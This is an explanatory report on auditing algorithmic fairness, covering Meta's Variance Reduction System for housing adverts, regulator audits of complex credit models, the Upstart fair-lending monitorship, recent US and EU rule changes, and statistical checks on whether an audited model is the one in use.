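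The VRS has to offset any skew that builds up before it starts. If 70 per cent of an advert's first 300 impressions go to women and the goal is an even split over 1,000, women must receive about 41 per cent of the remaining 700. Unlike the fairness shields described earlier, the VRS can't guarantee the final figure, because it changes only the advert's chance of winning each auction.

### The variance of one advert

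"Variance" in the settlement is not the usual statistical quantity. It is half the sum of the differences between each group's share of the eligible audience, e, and its share of the advert's impressions, d:

V = ½ Σ_g |e_g − d_g|.

Here is the calculation by race for an invented advert for a flat.

| Group | Eligible share | Share of impressions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 50% | 58% | 8 points |
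| Hispanic | 20% | 18% | 2 points |
| Black | 20% | 13% | 7 points |
| Other | 10% | 11% | 1 point |

The differences add up to 18 percentage points. Each misplaced impression is counted twice, once as a surplus in one group and once as a shortage in another, so the variance is half the total, or 9 per cent. For the shares to match, 9 of every 100 impressions would have to go to a different group.

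The settlement's targets use thresholds of 10 and 5 per cent. This advert misses the 5 per cent threshold but meets the 10 per cent one, even though Black users received 35 per cent fewer impressions than their eligible share. Meta calculates variance by sex separately, with two groups.

### Targets for the share of adverts

The targets set a minimum coverage, which is the percentage of housing adverts whose variance is within a threshold. Meta therefore didn't have to bring every advert within the thresholds.

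| Adverts counted | Measure | By 30 April 2023 | By 31 August 2023 | By 31 December 2023 and afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 300 impressions | Sex, within 10% | 80.6% | 84.8% | 90.2% |
| | Sex, within 5% | 68.5% | 73.4% | 78.3% |
| | Race, within 10% | 69.7% | 74.0% | 80.1% |
| | Race, within 5% | 48.5% | 52.6% | 56.8% |
| More than 1,000 impressions | Sex, within 10% | 82.6% | 87.2% | 91.7% |
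| | Sex, within 5% | 73.2% | 79.1% | 84.5% |
| | Race, within 10% | 72.2% | 76.1% | 81.0% |
| | Race, within 5% | 54.3% | 57.5% | 61.0% |

Adverts with fewer than 300 impressions don't count. In 2023 the calculation also left out any advert that began in one four-month period and ended in another. From 2024 Meta included every advert that ended during the period.

Even the final targets allowed about a fifth of adverts to exceed 10 per cent variance by race. If Meta missed a target, it had to explain the likely cause and how it would respond. After two misses in a row, either side could start a dispute procedure that might end in court.

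### Estimating race

Users can state their sex in their profiles, but Meta doesn't ask for their race, so it estimates race from surname and zip code with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. Suppose 60 per cent of people with a certain surname are white and 40 per cent are Black, and a zip code contains one in 10,000 of the country's white people and two in 10,000 of its Black people. For a person with that surname and zip code, the weights are 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for white and 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for Black, so the probability that this person is Black is 0.8 / (0.6 + 0.8), or about 57 per cent.

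Meta assigns a race when the probability exceeds 50 per cent, so it would count this person as Black. With a 60 per cent threshold, it would record the race as unknown and exclude the person's impressions from the calculation.

Guidehouse, the consultancy that reviewed Meta's compliance, tested both thresholds on about 10,000 artificial people. With the 50 per cent threshold, 96.0 per cent of the artificial adverts were within 10 per cent variance, compared with 59.5 per cent with the 60 per cent threshold. Guidehouse accepted Meta's choice because published research and industry practice support thresholds between 50 and 60 per cent. But it generated the artificial impressions at random, so real adverts might be much less sensitive to the threshold. Even so, the test shows that two accepted methods can produce very different coverage.

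Wrong estimates can also hide a disparity. Suppose the eligible audience is half Black and half white, and 40 per cent of an advert's impressions go to Black users. The true variance is 10 per cent. If the method mislabels a fifth of each group as the other, it will count 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 60 = 44 per cent of the impressions as going to Black users, and the measured variance will be 6 per cent.

### Adding noise for privacy

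Meta uses differential privacy, adding random numbers to the counts by race so that nobody can trace them back to an individual. When Meta processed Guidehouse's artificial data 30 times, the measured variance of one advert ranged from 2.9 to 26.3 per cent, although the impressions did not change.

On average, the noise made Meta look less compliant. It raised the mean variance from 5.0 to 6.7 per cent and lowered coverage at the 10 per cent threshold from 96.0 to 85.3 per cent. This makes sense, because any noise will push apart two sets of shares that match exactly.

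Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), the fifth report, describes two situations in which the noise could favour Meta. In the first, more adverts lie just above a threshold than just below it, so random changes will move more adverts into compliance than out of it. The second involves adverts with few impressions. Meta doesn't let a noisy count fall below zero, so noise can only add impressions for a group that never saw the advert. Guidehouse concluded that neither situation affected its verdict.

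Imana and colleagues criticise Meta for keeping the amount of noise secret. They write that Meta didn't tell the reviewer the amount either, but Guidehouse reports that the January 2023 agreement defines the noise settings.

### What the reviewer received

Meta proposed Guidehouse as the reviewer, and the Justice Department consented. For each period, Guidehouse received a table with one row per advert, containing a scrambled identifier, the start and end dates, the impressions for each group in the eligible and actual audiences, and Meta's variance figures.

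Guidehouse recalculated the variance of every advert and then the coverage. Over five periods, it compared 40 coverage figures with Meta's and found a difference of 0.0 per cent each time. This shows that Meta did the final arithmetic correctly, but the comparison could not have detected errors in the impression counts, because both calculations started from the same counts.

To test the earlier steps, Guidehouse built artificial users from census surnames and zip codes and compared the results of Meta's process with its own. The comparison could expose a programming error in the race estimates or the counting, but not a fault that affected only real data. Guidehouse had no user-level records to confirm that the reported impressions had happened, and it ran no adverts of its own. Meta also decided which adverts counted as housing and measured its own error rate in classifying them.

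The settlement allowed Guidehouse, the reviewer, to request any information it considered necessary to verify the targets, and the court could settle a dispute over a request. This was less restrictive than Imana and colleagues suggest when they say that the reviewer could not get privileged access to Meta's internal data. But the targets were fixed, and the review did not cover questions such as the cost to advertisers.

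A separate Meta settlement in August 2026, about teenagers' use of social media, gives its auditor a broader role. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that the auditor will have access to relevant data, systems, records and staff. The auditor will also set or approve the measures of compliance, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre on technology policy.

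### Five periods of results

Guidehouse found that Meta met all eight targets in each of the five periods with published reports. The table shows coverage for adverts with at least 300 impressions and gives the target in brackets.

| Period | Sex, within 10% | Sex, within 5% | Race, within 10% | Race, within 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–April 2023 | 87.6% (80.6%) | 78.1% (68.5%) | 75.6% (69.7%) | 52.1% (48.5%) |
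| May–August 2023 | 93.5% (84.8%) | 86.7% (73.4%) | 80.1% (74.0%) | 57.6% (52.6%) |
| September–December 2023 | 93.8% (90.2%) | 83.8% (78.3%) | 81.3% (80.1%) | 58.8% (56.8%) |
| January–April 2024 | 94.2% (90.2%) | 84.2% (78.3%) | 81.4% (80.1%) | 59.5% (56.8%) |
| May–August 2024 | 93.7% (90.2%) | 86.3% (78.3%) | 83.8% (80.1%) | 64.0% (56.8%) |

The narrowest margin was 1.2 percentage points, for race in late 2023. Minor measurement errors could matter with margins that small, and the reviewer found several.

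Meta measures the eligible audience from a sample of users. Guidehouse tested this on artificial data in its second report, *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023). Coverage by race at the 5 per cent threshold was 39.2 per cent for the full audience but 43.6 per cent for Meta's samples, so sampling made the result look better than it was in that test.

During the next review, Meta discovered that its software had been returning samples that were too small. According to Guidehouse's third report, *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), only 73.2 per cent of samples in late November and December 2023 contained all the users Meta had requested, although more than 99.7 per cent contained at least 385.

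Guidehouse regards 385 users as enough because a sample of that size has a margin of error of 5 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence. But 5 points is as large as the stricter variance threshold. If half the eligible audience are women, a sample of 385 could easily be 46 or 54 per cent women. Most samples were far larger, and an advert that ran for several days had several samples, which reduces the error. Guidehouse also estimated that the smallest samples could have inflated coverage by less than Meta's margin over each target.

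Meta replaced the software on 16 January 2024. The fourth report, Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), found a different problem. Meta had left out some housing adverts that also carried another label, such as credit or employment. Guidehouse added them back, and Meta still met every target.

### The end of court oversight

The settlement's four-year term ran out on 27 June 2026. The settlement does not renew automatically, and the court kept its power to enforce the terms only for that period. Unless the court changed the date, Meta's legal duty to run the VRS ended then.

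No public announcement confirms how the oversight ended. The Justice Department's web page on the case dates from January 2025 and lists no report after the fifth. Meta promised to post further reports in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023), but the latest update to that account dates from December 2023. The fifth report covers adverts up to August 2024, which leaves almost 22 months of the term without published results. More reports may exist, because the settlement required Meta and the reviewer to send them to the Justice Department but didn't require anyone to publish them.

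In September 2026, Meta's help page still mentioned housing adverts in its guidance on special categories, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' policies. An advertiser's housing label switches on the VRS, but the label could remain even if Meta no longer ran the system.

### Running the same advert twice

Guidehouse's figures don't show what coverage would have been without the VRS. Imana and colleagues tested this from outside by buying pairs of identical adverts and labelling only one of each pair as housing. They used adverts for other products, because Meta can reject a housing advert that lacks the label.

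The six adverts were for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. The researchers chose them because their delivery was likely to skew towards one group. Each ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20 and received about 1,500 impressions on average. With three audiences and separate tests for race and sex, the experiment had 36 pairs.

The researchers built the audiences from North Carolina's voter records, which list race and sex. Each audience had 30,000 people, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Meta tells advertisers which regions their adverts reached but not the race of the viewers, so for the race tests the researchers took Black voters from some regions and white voters from others. Each viewer's region then indicated their race.

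Variance by race exceeded 10 per cent in all 18 pairs without the VRS. With it, variance was below 10 per cent in all 18 and below 5 per cent in 15. Variance by sex was already below 5 per cent in 15 of 18 pairs without the VRS.

Meta doesn't disclose the make-up of the eligible audience, so these results depend on an estimate of it. The researchers used the average audience of the adverts that ran with the VRS, which was 42 per cent Black and 45 per cent male. This is partly circular, because if the VRS steered every advert towards the same wrong audience, the adverts would still be close to their own average and appear to have low variance. A second estimate, based on the number of people on the researchers' lists whom Meta could match to an account, gave 43 per cent Black and 45 per cent male, so the circularity probably didn't distort the results much.

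Meta had voluntarily extended the VRS to employment and credit adverts in October 2023, without court-ordered targets. The researchers tested the employment and credit labels with the hair-product advert. Black users received 60 to 65 per cent of impressions without a label, 55 to 60 per cent with an employment or credit label, and 43 to 44 per cent with a housing label. The test covered only one advert shown to three audiences, but it suggests that Meta applied a weaker correction where it had no legal target to meet.

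### Fewer people for the same money

The VRS made adverts more expensive. On the same budget, the version with the housing label reached 9.8 per cent fewer people on average, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12.0 per cent more. The two versions ran on different audiences to avoid bidding against each other, so chance differences in competition affected individual pairs. The design also can't separate the effect of the VRS from any other effect the housing label has on delivery.

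The auction formula would predict a higher cost. Raising the bid for one group makes the advert win auctions it would otherwise have lost to a better-matched rival, and lowering the bid for another group makes it lose auctions it could have won cheaply.

In four of six comparisons for the hair-product advert, the researchers found that it reached fewer people in both groups. They call this levelling down, because the shares became more equal without the advert reaching more people in either group. The settlement doesn't prevent this, since variance depends only on shares. An advert that reaches half as many people in every group has the same variance as before.

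Imana and colleagues then tried a simpler correction, splitting the $20 into four $5 campaigns for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In most of 36 comparisons, this reached more people than the VRS did in each group they examined, at a lower cost per person. But the researchers knew each voter's recorded race, whereas Meta would have to rely on estimates. Meta would also have to split the budget itself, because it doesn't let housing advertisers target by sex. Separate budgets for each race could face the same legal objection as separate approval thresholds.

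Austin, a Meta vice president, presents the VRS as progress in a field whose methods are still evolving and argues that Meta couldn't wait for a consensus. That account predates the experiment and doesn't discuss costs to advertisers. The paper includes no reply from Meta.

### What a good score can hide

The VRS compares an advert's viewers with the people eligible to see it, so it does not detect skew in the eligible audience. If a landlord uploads a list of past tenants who are 90 per cent white, an advert shown to white users 90 per cent of the time has a variance of zero. The settlement reduced this problem by restricting targeting options, but the researchers could still upload lists of named people for adverts labelled as housing. Their lists were half Black, but the eligible audience was about 43 per cent Black because Meta matched more of the white voters to accounts.

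The measure also counts impressions instead of people. Imana and colleagues give the example of an advert shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman. Each sex receives half of the impressions, so the variance is zero if the eligible audience is evenly split.

A single total for each advert can hide the exclusion of a small group. If 8 per cent of the eligible audience are Black, an advert that no Black user sees can have a variance of 8 per cent and meet the 10 per cent threshold. The category "other" combines Asian Americans, Native Americans and everyone else outside the three named groups, so a shortage in one of these groups can offset a surplus in another.

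Testing race and sex separately can also miss disparities between groups defined by both. Suppose Black women, Black men, white women and white men each make up a quarter of the eligible audience, and an advert goes only to Black women and white men, in equal numbers. Each race and each sex gets half of the impressions, so both variances are zero, although Black men and white women never see the advert. The system doesn't measure religion, disability or family status, although the complaint alleged discrimination on those grounds too.

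Coverage gives every advert the same weight, whether it has 1,000 impressions or a million. A target of 81 per cent coverage can therefore be met even if the largest 19 per cent of adverts all miss the threshold. Imana and colleagues examined 32,867 political adverts, for which Meta publishes data, and found that the largest 19 per cent accounted for 78.9 per cent of all impressions.

The calculation shows only what the target permits. In practice, coverage was higher among adverts with more than 1,000 impressions than among all those with at least 300, in every period and on every measure. This is weak evidence that Meta didn't neglect large campaigns, because an advert with 1,000 impressions is still small and chance variation is greater in the smallest adverts. Guidehouse could have settled the question from the table it already had by dividing the combined impressions of the adverts that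 met each threshold by the total impressions.

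## Consumer lending: what an audit with limited information can enforce

Guidehouse worked mainly from a table of counts that Meta supplied. A regulator examining a lender's credit model may not learn much even with full access, because a modern credit model can combine more than 500 facts about a borrower in ways that its own developers struggle to describe. The regulator therefore relies on a simplified description of the model, and the lender knows in advance which description the regulator will use.

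### Following instructions on five variables

Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, treat this as a game between a lender and a regulator. The lender wants the model that best predicts repayment. The regulator wants accuracy too, but dislikes a gap between the average scores of majority and minority applicants, so it would maximise

−E[(y − f(x))²] − λ(E[f(x) | majority] − E[f(x) | minority]).

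Here y is 1 if a borrower repays and 0 otherwise, f(x) is the model's predicted probability of repayment, and λ is the weight the regulator puts on the gap. The lender's objective is the same formula with λ = 0.

The regulator never sees f itself. It sees the coefficients from a regression of the model's scores on a few chosen variables, x_S, and can require those coefficients to equal some target β. The lender may then use any model that meets the requirement, and its best choice is

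f̂(x) = x_S β + r(x),

where r(x) is the part of the lender's favourite model that the regression doesn't capture. The lender follows the regulator's instructions on the audited variables and does as it likes with everything else.

Suppose a lender's honest estimate of the chance of repayment is

0.80 − 0.20 × (missed a payment) − 0.10 × (short credit history).

A fifth of applicants have missed a payment, regardless of their group or the length of their credit history. The two groups are the same size, but 60 per cent of minority applicants have short histories, against 20 per cent of other applicants, so minority applicants score 4 percentage points lower on average. Suppose the lender wants fewer minority customers and raises the penalty for a short history from 0.10 to 0.30. It also raises the starting figure to 0.88, which keeps the overall average the same, and the gap grows to 12 points.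 An auditor who regresses the scores on missed payments gets exactly the same coefficients before and after the change, but one who looks at short histories sees that the penalty has risen.

An "agnostic" audit, as Blattner and colleagues call it, chooses the variables that explain more of the variation in the honest scores, so it would favor missed payments. A "targeted" audit examines the variables on which the lender's and the regulator's interests diverge. Blattner and colleagues prove that a regulator concerned about a gap between groups should audit the variables that best predict group membership, even if those variables predict repayment poorly.

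### Whether to ban complex models

The regulator could instead require a model simple enough to read in full. Five coefficients completely describe a linear formula with five variables, so the lender can't hide a distortion in it. But a simple model predicts less well, so the lender refuses more people who would have repaid and approves more who will default.

When the two sides want different predictions for the same applicants, allowing complex models and auditing a description of them is better for the regulator if

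min_β E[(f_L − f_R − x_S β)²] < min_β E[(f_R − x_T β)²].

f_L and f_R are the models that the lender and the regulator would each choose, and x_S and x_T are the variables in the audit and in the simple model. The left side measures how much of their disagreement the audit would miss. The right side measures how much of the regulator's own ideal model a simple formula would fail to reproduce. A ban on complexity therefore makes sense if the disagreement is large and hard to summarise, or if a simple formula predicts almost as well.

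A ban can even create a disagreement. Suppose a hospital and a software vendor agree on how each symptom affects the risk of a disease but care about different patients. They would want the same predictions from a fully flexible model. But a restricted formula trades accuracy for some patients against accuracy for others, and each side would want a different tradeoff.

### The test on credit records

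In the July 2023 version of the paper, the researchers used about 300,000 credit files of people who had opened a credit card in 2012. They trained a model on 518 variables to predict whether each person would avoid default for two years. They estimated minority status from names and addresses, and about a fifth of the sample belonged to a minority. Each audit covered five variables. The simulated lender approved anyone with a predicted repayment probability of at least 85 per cent.

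| Model | Majority's lead in approvals (points) | Majority's lead in average score (points) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex, no audit | 4.55 | 10.13 | 0.0934 |
| Complex, agnostic audit | 0.87 | 4.56 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, targeted audit | 0.04 | 3.98 | 0.1031 |
| Simple, lender's choice | 1.79 | 6.20 | 0.1103 |
| Simple, regulator's choice | 1.00 | 3.48 | 0.1142 |
| Complex, regulator's choice | −2.33 | 0.92 | 0.1077 |

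The targeted audit almost eliminated the approval gap and raised squared error by about 10 per cent. Blattner and colleagues describe this loss of predictive power as small, but it is more than half of what the lender would lose by switching to its preferred simple model.

The published figures imply a λ of about 0.31, which lets us estimate how much each audit helped the regulator. The agnostic audit recovered roughly 57 per cent of what the regulator loses by leaving the lender unregulated, and the targeted audit recovered about 66 per cent. Banning complex models recovered nothing. Even if the regulator chose the simple model itself, it would do about as well as if it left the lender unregulated.

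In a second experiment, the regulator wanted accurate predictions in a recession. The researchers assumed that 50,000 recently rejected applicants would all default in a recession and all repay in good times. The choice of variables mattered less here, since the agnostic audit recovered 81 per cent of the possible improvement in recession accuracy and the targeted audit recovered 84 per cent.

The recession figures don't fully support the paper's conclusion that both sides prefer an audited complex model to a simple one. The lender gives the recession a weight of 20 per cent, which makes its average error 0.123 with the simple model it would choose itself and 0.130 or 0.131 with an audited complex model. The lender is better off with the audit only if the regulator would otherwise choose the simple model for it.

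The lender in these experiments was indifferent to race, but an earlier version of the paper, from August 2021, simulated a hostile one. Blattner and colleagues trained a neural network to make the gap between groups as wide as possible without losing much predictive power, while still giving the regulator an acceptable description. The agnostic audit cut the gap, measured in the log-odds of repayment, by more than 40 per cent. The targeted audit cut it by more than half, to close to the level the regulator preferred.

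### Compliant where the test looks

A lender that trains its model to pass a known test will comply on what the test measures and follow its own preferences elsewhere. In the first experiment, the targeted audit made approval rates almost equal, but the average scores still differed by 4 points. If the lender also used the scores to set interest rates, minority borrowers would tend to pay more. The approval gap might also reappear at a cut-off other than 85 per cent.

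A lender that optimises against a test moves the distortion to wherever it is most profitable, whereas an imitating model's errors can favour anyone. A pass is therefore weaker evidence if the lender trained against the same test. An auditor can compensate by keeping some checks out of the training target, such as the gap between groups at several cut-offs or in the interest rates that borrowers pay.

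### Rules that take effect at different stages

Blattner and colleagues argue against judging a lender only by its results, which a regulator could do without a description of the lender's model. They argue that a lender becomes too cautious if it will be punished for outcomes it can't fully control. It might refuse every risky borrower in case a recession comes, or refuse qualified applicants from one group in case the next applicants from another group are weaker.

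A regulator can also choose when to check a rule, but Gillis and colleagues point out that the check can't come before the stage the rule governs. A regulator can check a ban on using race as an input even before training, as a condition of a licence, but it can check a rule about results, such as a maximum default rate, only once the results exist.

A regulator can save a lot of money by waiting to examine a lender's model until the lender's approval statistics look bad. Suppose checking the statistics costs $2,000 per lender and a full examination of the model costs $100,000. If the regulator examines only the tenth of lenders with the worst statistics, it spends an average of $12,000 per lender. However, some borrowers will already have suffered before the examination, and a distortion that doesn't affect the statistics will never trigger one.

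The US doctrine of disparate impact, which covers neutral policies that fall more heavily on a protected group, works in this delayed way. A disparity in results opens the case, but the outcome depends on whether the lender can justify its model. The test has three steps:

1. Does the model disproportionately harm a protected group?
2. Does it serve a legitimate business need?
3. Is there a less discriminatory alternative that would still serve that need?

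Outputs can answer the first question but not the third.

### Two models with the same results for the lender

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and 60 in each group would repay. The lender could use either of these models.

| | Approved in A | Of whom repay | Approved in B | Of whom repay | Total loans | Total defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 30 | 100 | 20 |
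| Model 2 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 40 | 100 | 20 |

The lender makes 100 loans with either model, of which 20 default. Model 1 approves group B at two thirds of group A's rate, while Model 2 approves both groups at the same rate. If the lender uses Model 1 but could have built Model 2, then Model 2 is a less discriminatory alternative that would cost the lender nothing.

An auditor who tests Model 1 will find the disparity, but can't learn whether Model 2 is possible, however many queries they run. Suppose Model 2 uses records of rent payments to identify ten additional reliable borrowers in group B. The lender can build it if rent payments predict repayment, but not otherwise. Model 1 ignores rent, so its outputs are the same in either case. To find out whether Model 2 is possible, the auditor needs the borrowers' data, their repayment history and the means to train other models.

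### The agreement with Upstart

Upstart, a US lending platform, had a monitor with that kind of access. Its machine-learning model approves and prices consumer loans for banks and investors, using borrowers' education among other inputs. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that graduates of colleges serving mainly Black or Hispanic students could pay more than similar borrowers who attended other colleges. Upstart disputed the findings, but in December 2020 it agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor.

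Before testing began, Upstart had changed its model to group colleges by graduates' incomes instead of students' average admission-test scores. It also adjusted the incomes for colleges where at least 80 per cent of students belonged to one racial group. If graduates of such a college earned 10 per cent more than the average for these colleges, the model treated them as earning 10 per cent more than the average for all colleges.

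The agreement, which the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020) published, let the monitor choose its tests after reviewing Upstart's data. With two specialist firms, the monitor retrained versions of the model and ran applicants through a pricing program that Upstart supplied. Confidentiality safeguards made the work much slower than an internal review. The public reports leave out the actual approval ratios and the definition of Upstart's accuracy measure, so outsiders can't repeat the calculations.

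### Disparities and proxies

The third report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), divides the protected group's approval rate by the comparison group's. If 44 per cent of Black applicants and 50 per cent of white applicants are approved, the ratio is 0.88. The monitor investigated further if the disparity was statistically significant and the ratio was below 0.90. For interest rates, the threshold for further investigation was a difference in averages of more than 0.30 standard deviations.

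Unlike the regressions on Illinois car insurance, these comparisons did not adjust for risk. The monitor reasoned that even a legitimate measure of risk might have a less discriminatory substitute, and that adjusting for it would end the search for one too early. Only Black applicants had an approval ratio below 0.90. No difference in interest rates reached the threshold. The monitor stressed that the approval gap did not by itself show a violation, and that in its experience it was not unusual for a credit model to have a significant disparity for at least one group.

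Relman Colfax also looked for close proxies, meaning variables that predict repayment solely or largely because they reveal a protected characteristic. It found none for race, national origin or sex. Some variables were good at identifying people aged 62 or over, but the monitor found no evidence that they predicted repayment for that reason. Lenders often cap such variables, for example by treating every credit account older than ten years as ten years old. Upstart put its own capping policy in writing after seeing the results and later tightened it.

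These tests examined one variable at a time, but a machine-learned model can combine variables. Suppose two yes-or-no facts are each equally common in two groups, but the answers always match in one group and always differ in the other. Neither fact alone helps predict a person's group, but together they determine it. The monitor acknowledged that it could not rule out such proxies.

### The search for a fairer model

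The monitor's team searched for less discriminatory alternatives by retraining Upstart's model with many combinations of its variables and many training settings, recording each version's error and approval ratios. The team would not recommend a model that was meaningfully less accurate or that created a serious new disparity for another group.

The monitor had to decide what "meaningfully" meant. Upstart tests a model by splitting the data into parts, training on all but one and measuring the error on the part left out, and repeating this for each part. The average error is uncertain because a different set of borrowers would have given a slightly different figure. The monitor estimated a standard error of 10 points on Upstart's scale and treated any alternative within 10 points of the current model as good enough. It argued that Upstart accepts this much uncertainty whenever it releases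 a model.

Most candidates failed. The monitor described two in detail.

| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Approval ratios | Better for Black and Hispanic applicants | At least 0.90 for every group tested |
| Loans that applicants accept | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Model 2 was within the range and Model 4 was not. Either model would have earned Upstart more in fees, because more people would have taken loans, but its partners would have expected lower profits. The profit estimates are based on the assumption that the current model's predictions are exactly right, so any disagreement between an alternative and the current model counts as the alternative's mistake. Nobody knows how the applicants Upstart refused would have repaid. When the monitor looked only at predictions of default,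 leaving out early repayment, Model 2 did as well as the current model.

A separate experiment suggested that small differences in error may not last. The monitor trained a baseline and a fairer alternative on loans made before December 2018. On held-out loans from the same years, the alternative's error was 8.9 points higher. On loans from early 2019 it was only 0.4 points higher, and the alternative did better on two of five subsets. But the team had used data up to 2021 to decide which variables to drop, and this may have helped the alternative.

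Upstart updated its model before the monitor finished, so Model 2 was already out of date. The monitor therefore recommended its method for future updates instead of a particular model.

### How much accuracy a lender must give up

The final report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), records that Upstart adopted nearly all of the recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold and tests before every update, but rejected the 10-point range. Upstart directly measures the difference between two models on the same borrowers, and it argued that its business depends on giving investors the most accurate predictions possible.

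An invented example shows why the monitor and Upstart could disagree about the same numbers. Suppose the current model's errors on five subsets are 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120, and the alternative's are 5 points higher on each. The current model's average error is 100, with a standard error of about 7. The alternative averages 105, which is within one standard error, so it passes the monitor's test. But Upstart's comparison would reject it because it was worse by the same amount on every subset.

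Upstart's method is better for finding out whether one model is less accurate than another. But it doesn't show whether the difference matters, and with enough data it would reject an alternative for a trivial loss of accuracy. The monitor's range doesn't measure commercial importance either, because it depends on how much testing the lender does. With fifteen subsets instead of five, the monitor calculated a range of about 5 points, which Model 2 would barely have met. A limit based on money, such as the largest fall in profit the lender accepts when it changes a model for other reasons, would show more directly whether the difference matters. Relman Colfax reports that some lenders do something similar, by accepting the same loss of accuracy in a fairer model as they accept in routine monitoring.

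The monitor warned that a lender that accepts no loss of accuracy will rarely adopt a fairer model, because it has already tuned its existing model for accuracy. An elaborate testing programme could then become "window-dressing". Upstart said its stricter approach could still reduce disparities substantially, but the monitor did not verify this. Upstart and the monitor never agreed, and the monitorship ended in March 2024.

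### US law after July 2026

In its recommendations, the monitor assumed that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main US law against discrimination in lending, covers disparate impact. In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 directed agencies to remove disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) proposed a rule under which the Act does not cover disparate impact, and it published the final version on 22 April 2026. The law firm Husch Blackwell (2026) reports that the CFPB adopted the rule as proposed after receiving about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed.

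The CFPB's rule took effect on 21 July 2026. It deletes the "effects test" from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), and states that the act doesn't recognise disparate-impact liability. The deleted text dated from 1977 and said the act's legislative history showed that Congress intended an effects test. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, objects that the change contradicts 50 years of consistent authority. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) notes that courts may not accept the CFPB's reading.

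For a personal loan like Upstart's, federal regulation therefore no longer supports a duty to look for a less discriminatory model, although a borrower could still argue in court that the act itself imposes that duty. Intentional discrimination remains illegal, including through a close proxy, so proxy tests still serve a legal purpose. Mortgages also come under the Fair Housing Act, which the new rule doesn't amend. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact.

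The rule also adds prohibitions and conditions on special-purpose credit programmes, which let lenders offer better terms to disadvantaged groups. Upstart had proposed such a programme during the monitorship, with lower rates based on the applicant's neighbourhood. The monitor and the two advocacy groups declined to collaborate on it.

### The EU's duties and dates

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. It does the same for systems that assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance, but not in car or home insurance.

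Developers of high-risk systems must maintain a risk management process (Article 9), use relevant and representative data and examine it for bias (Article 10), and document how their systems meet the requirements. In most cases, developers of credit-scoring systems assess compliance themselves, without an outside certifier. Before first using these systems, lenders and insurers must assess the systems' effects on fundamental rights. Under Article 79, national authorities can investigate a system already in use.

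In Gillis and colleagues' terms, Articles 9 and 10 are rules about development that a regulator can check before or after release. The researchers also class Article 9 as an obligation to evaluate, because it requires a firm to identify and manage risks without prescribing a result. The act sets no maximum disparity and doesn't specify how much accuracy a lender should give up for a fairer model, so it would not have settled the dispute over Upstart.

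These duties won't apply to credit scoring and the other listed uses until 2 December 2027. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them, as the National Law Review (2026) reports. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the amendment also widens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. This could help lenders that have never been able to compare groups because they don't record race or health.

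## Whether the audited model is the one in use

Upstart updated its lending model before the monitor had finished testing the old one. An audit can go out of date this way even when the firm acts in good faith. A firm can also deliberately give an auditor different answers from the ones it gives customers, or change the model after passing the audit.

*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) cites two discrepancies at Meta, either of which could have an innocent cause. Scientists found inconsistencies in data the company had shared with them, and critics found that Facebook's recommendation algorithm had behaved differently before and during an academic study.

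The simplest way to audit the model in use is for the auditor to pose as an ordinary customer, much as Imana and colleagues did when they bought adverts. This is harder with a lender, because lenders check each applicant's identity and an audit may need thousands of queries.

### Checking replies against known answers

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues study an auditor who holds a private set of cases with known right answers, such as old loan applications with known repayment records. The auditor submits the cases and checks whether the replies show a disparity between groups and whether they are about as accurate as a good model's would be. Replies that show no disparity but contain too many errors suggest that the firm altered them.

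Suppose the auditor has 500 cases from each of two groups, and the right answer was approval for 300 people in group A and 250 in group B. Replies that approve both groups at the same rate must be wrong in at least 50 of the 1,000 cases, or 5 per cent. No such replies can pass if the auditor tolerates errors in only 4 per cent of cases, but some may if the limit is 15 per cent. If the right answer was approval for 300 people in each group, replies can be perfectly accurate and show no gap, so the comparison can't expose anything.

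In this example, the auditor would wrongly accuse a firm that had genuinely equalised its approval rates, because that firm would make the same errors. The researchers rule this out by assuming that an honest firm's model is always accurate enough to pass.

They then calculate the chance of catching a firm that alters its replies just enough to remove the disparity. Let δ be the distance from the right answers to the nearest replies without a disparity, τ the largest distance the auditor tolerates, and n the number of cases. The chance is

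P = 1 − (1/Wₙ) [ ∫ sinⁿθ dθ + (δ/τ)(1 − δ²/τ²)^((n−1)/2) ],

where the integral runs from 0 to arccos(δ/τ), and Wₙ is the same integral taken from 0 to π/2. (The paper prints the plus sign inside the brackets as a minus, which can produce probabilities above one.) P is 0 when δ = 0 and 1 when δ = τ. If δ is a tenth of τ, the auditor catches the firm about 20 per cent of the time with 100 cases, 83 per cent with 500 and 98 per cent with 1,000.

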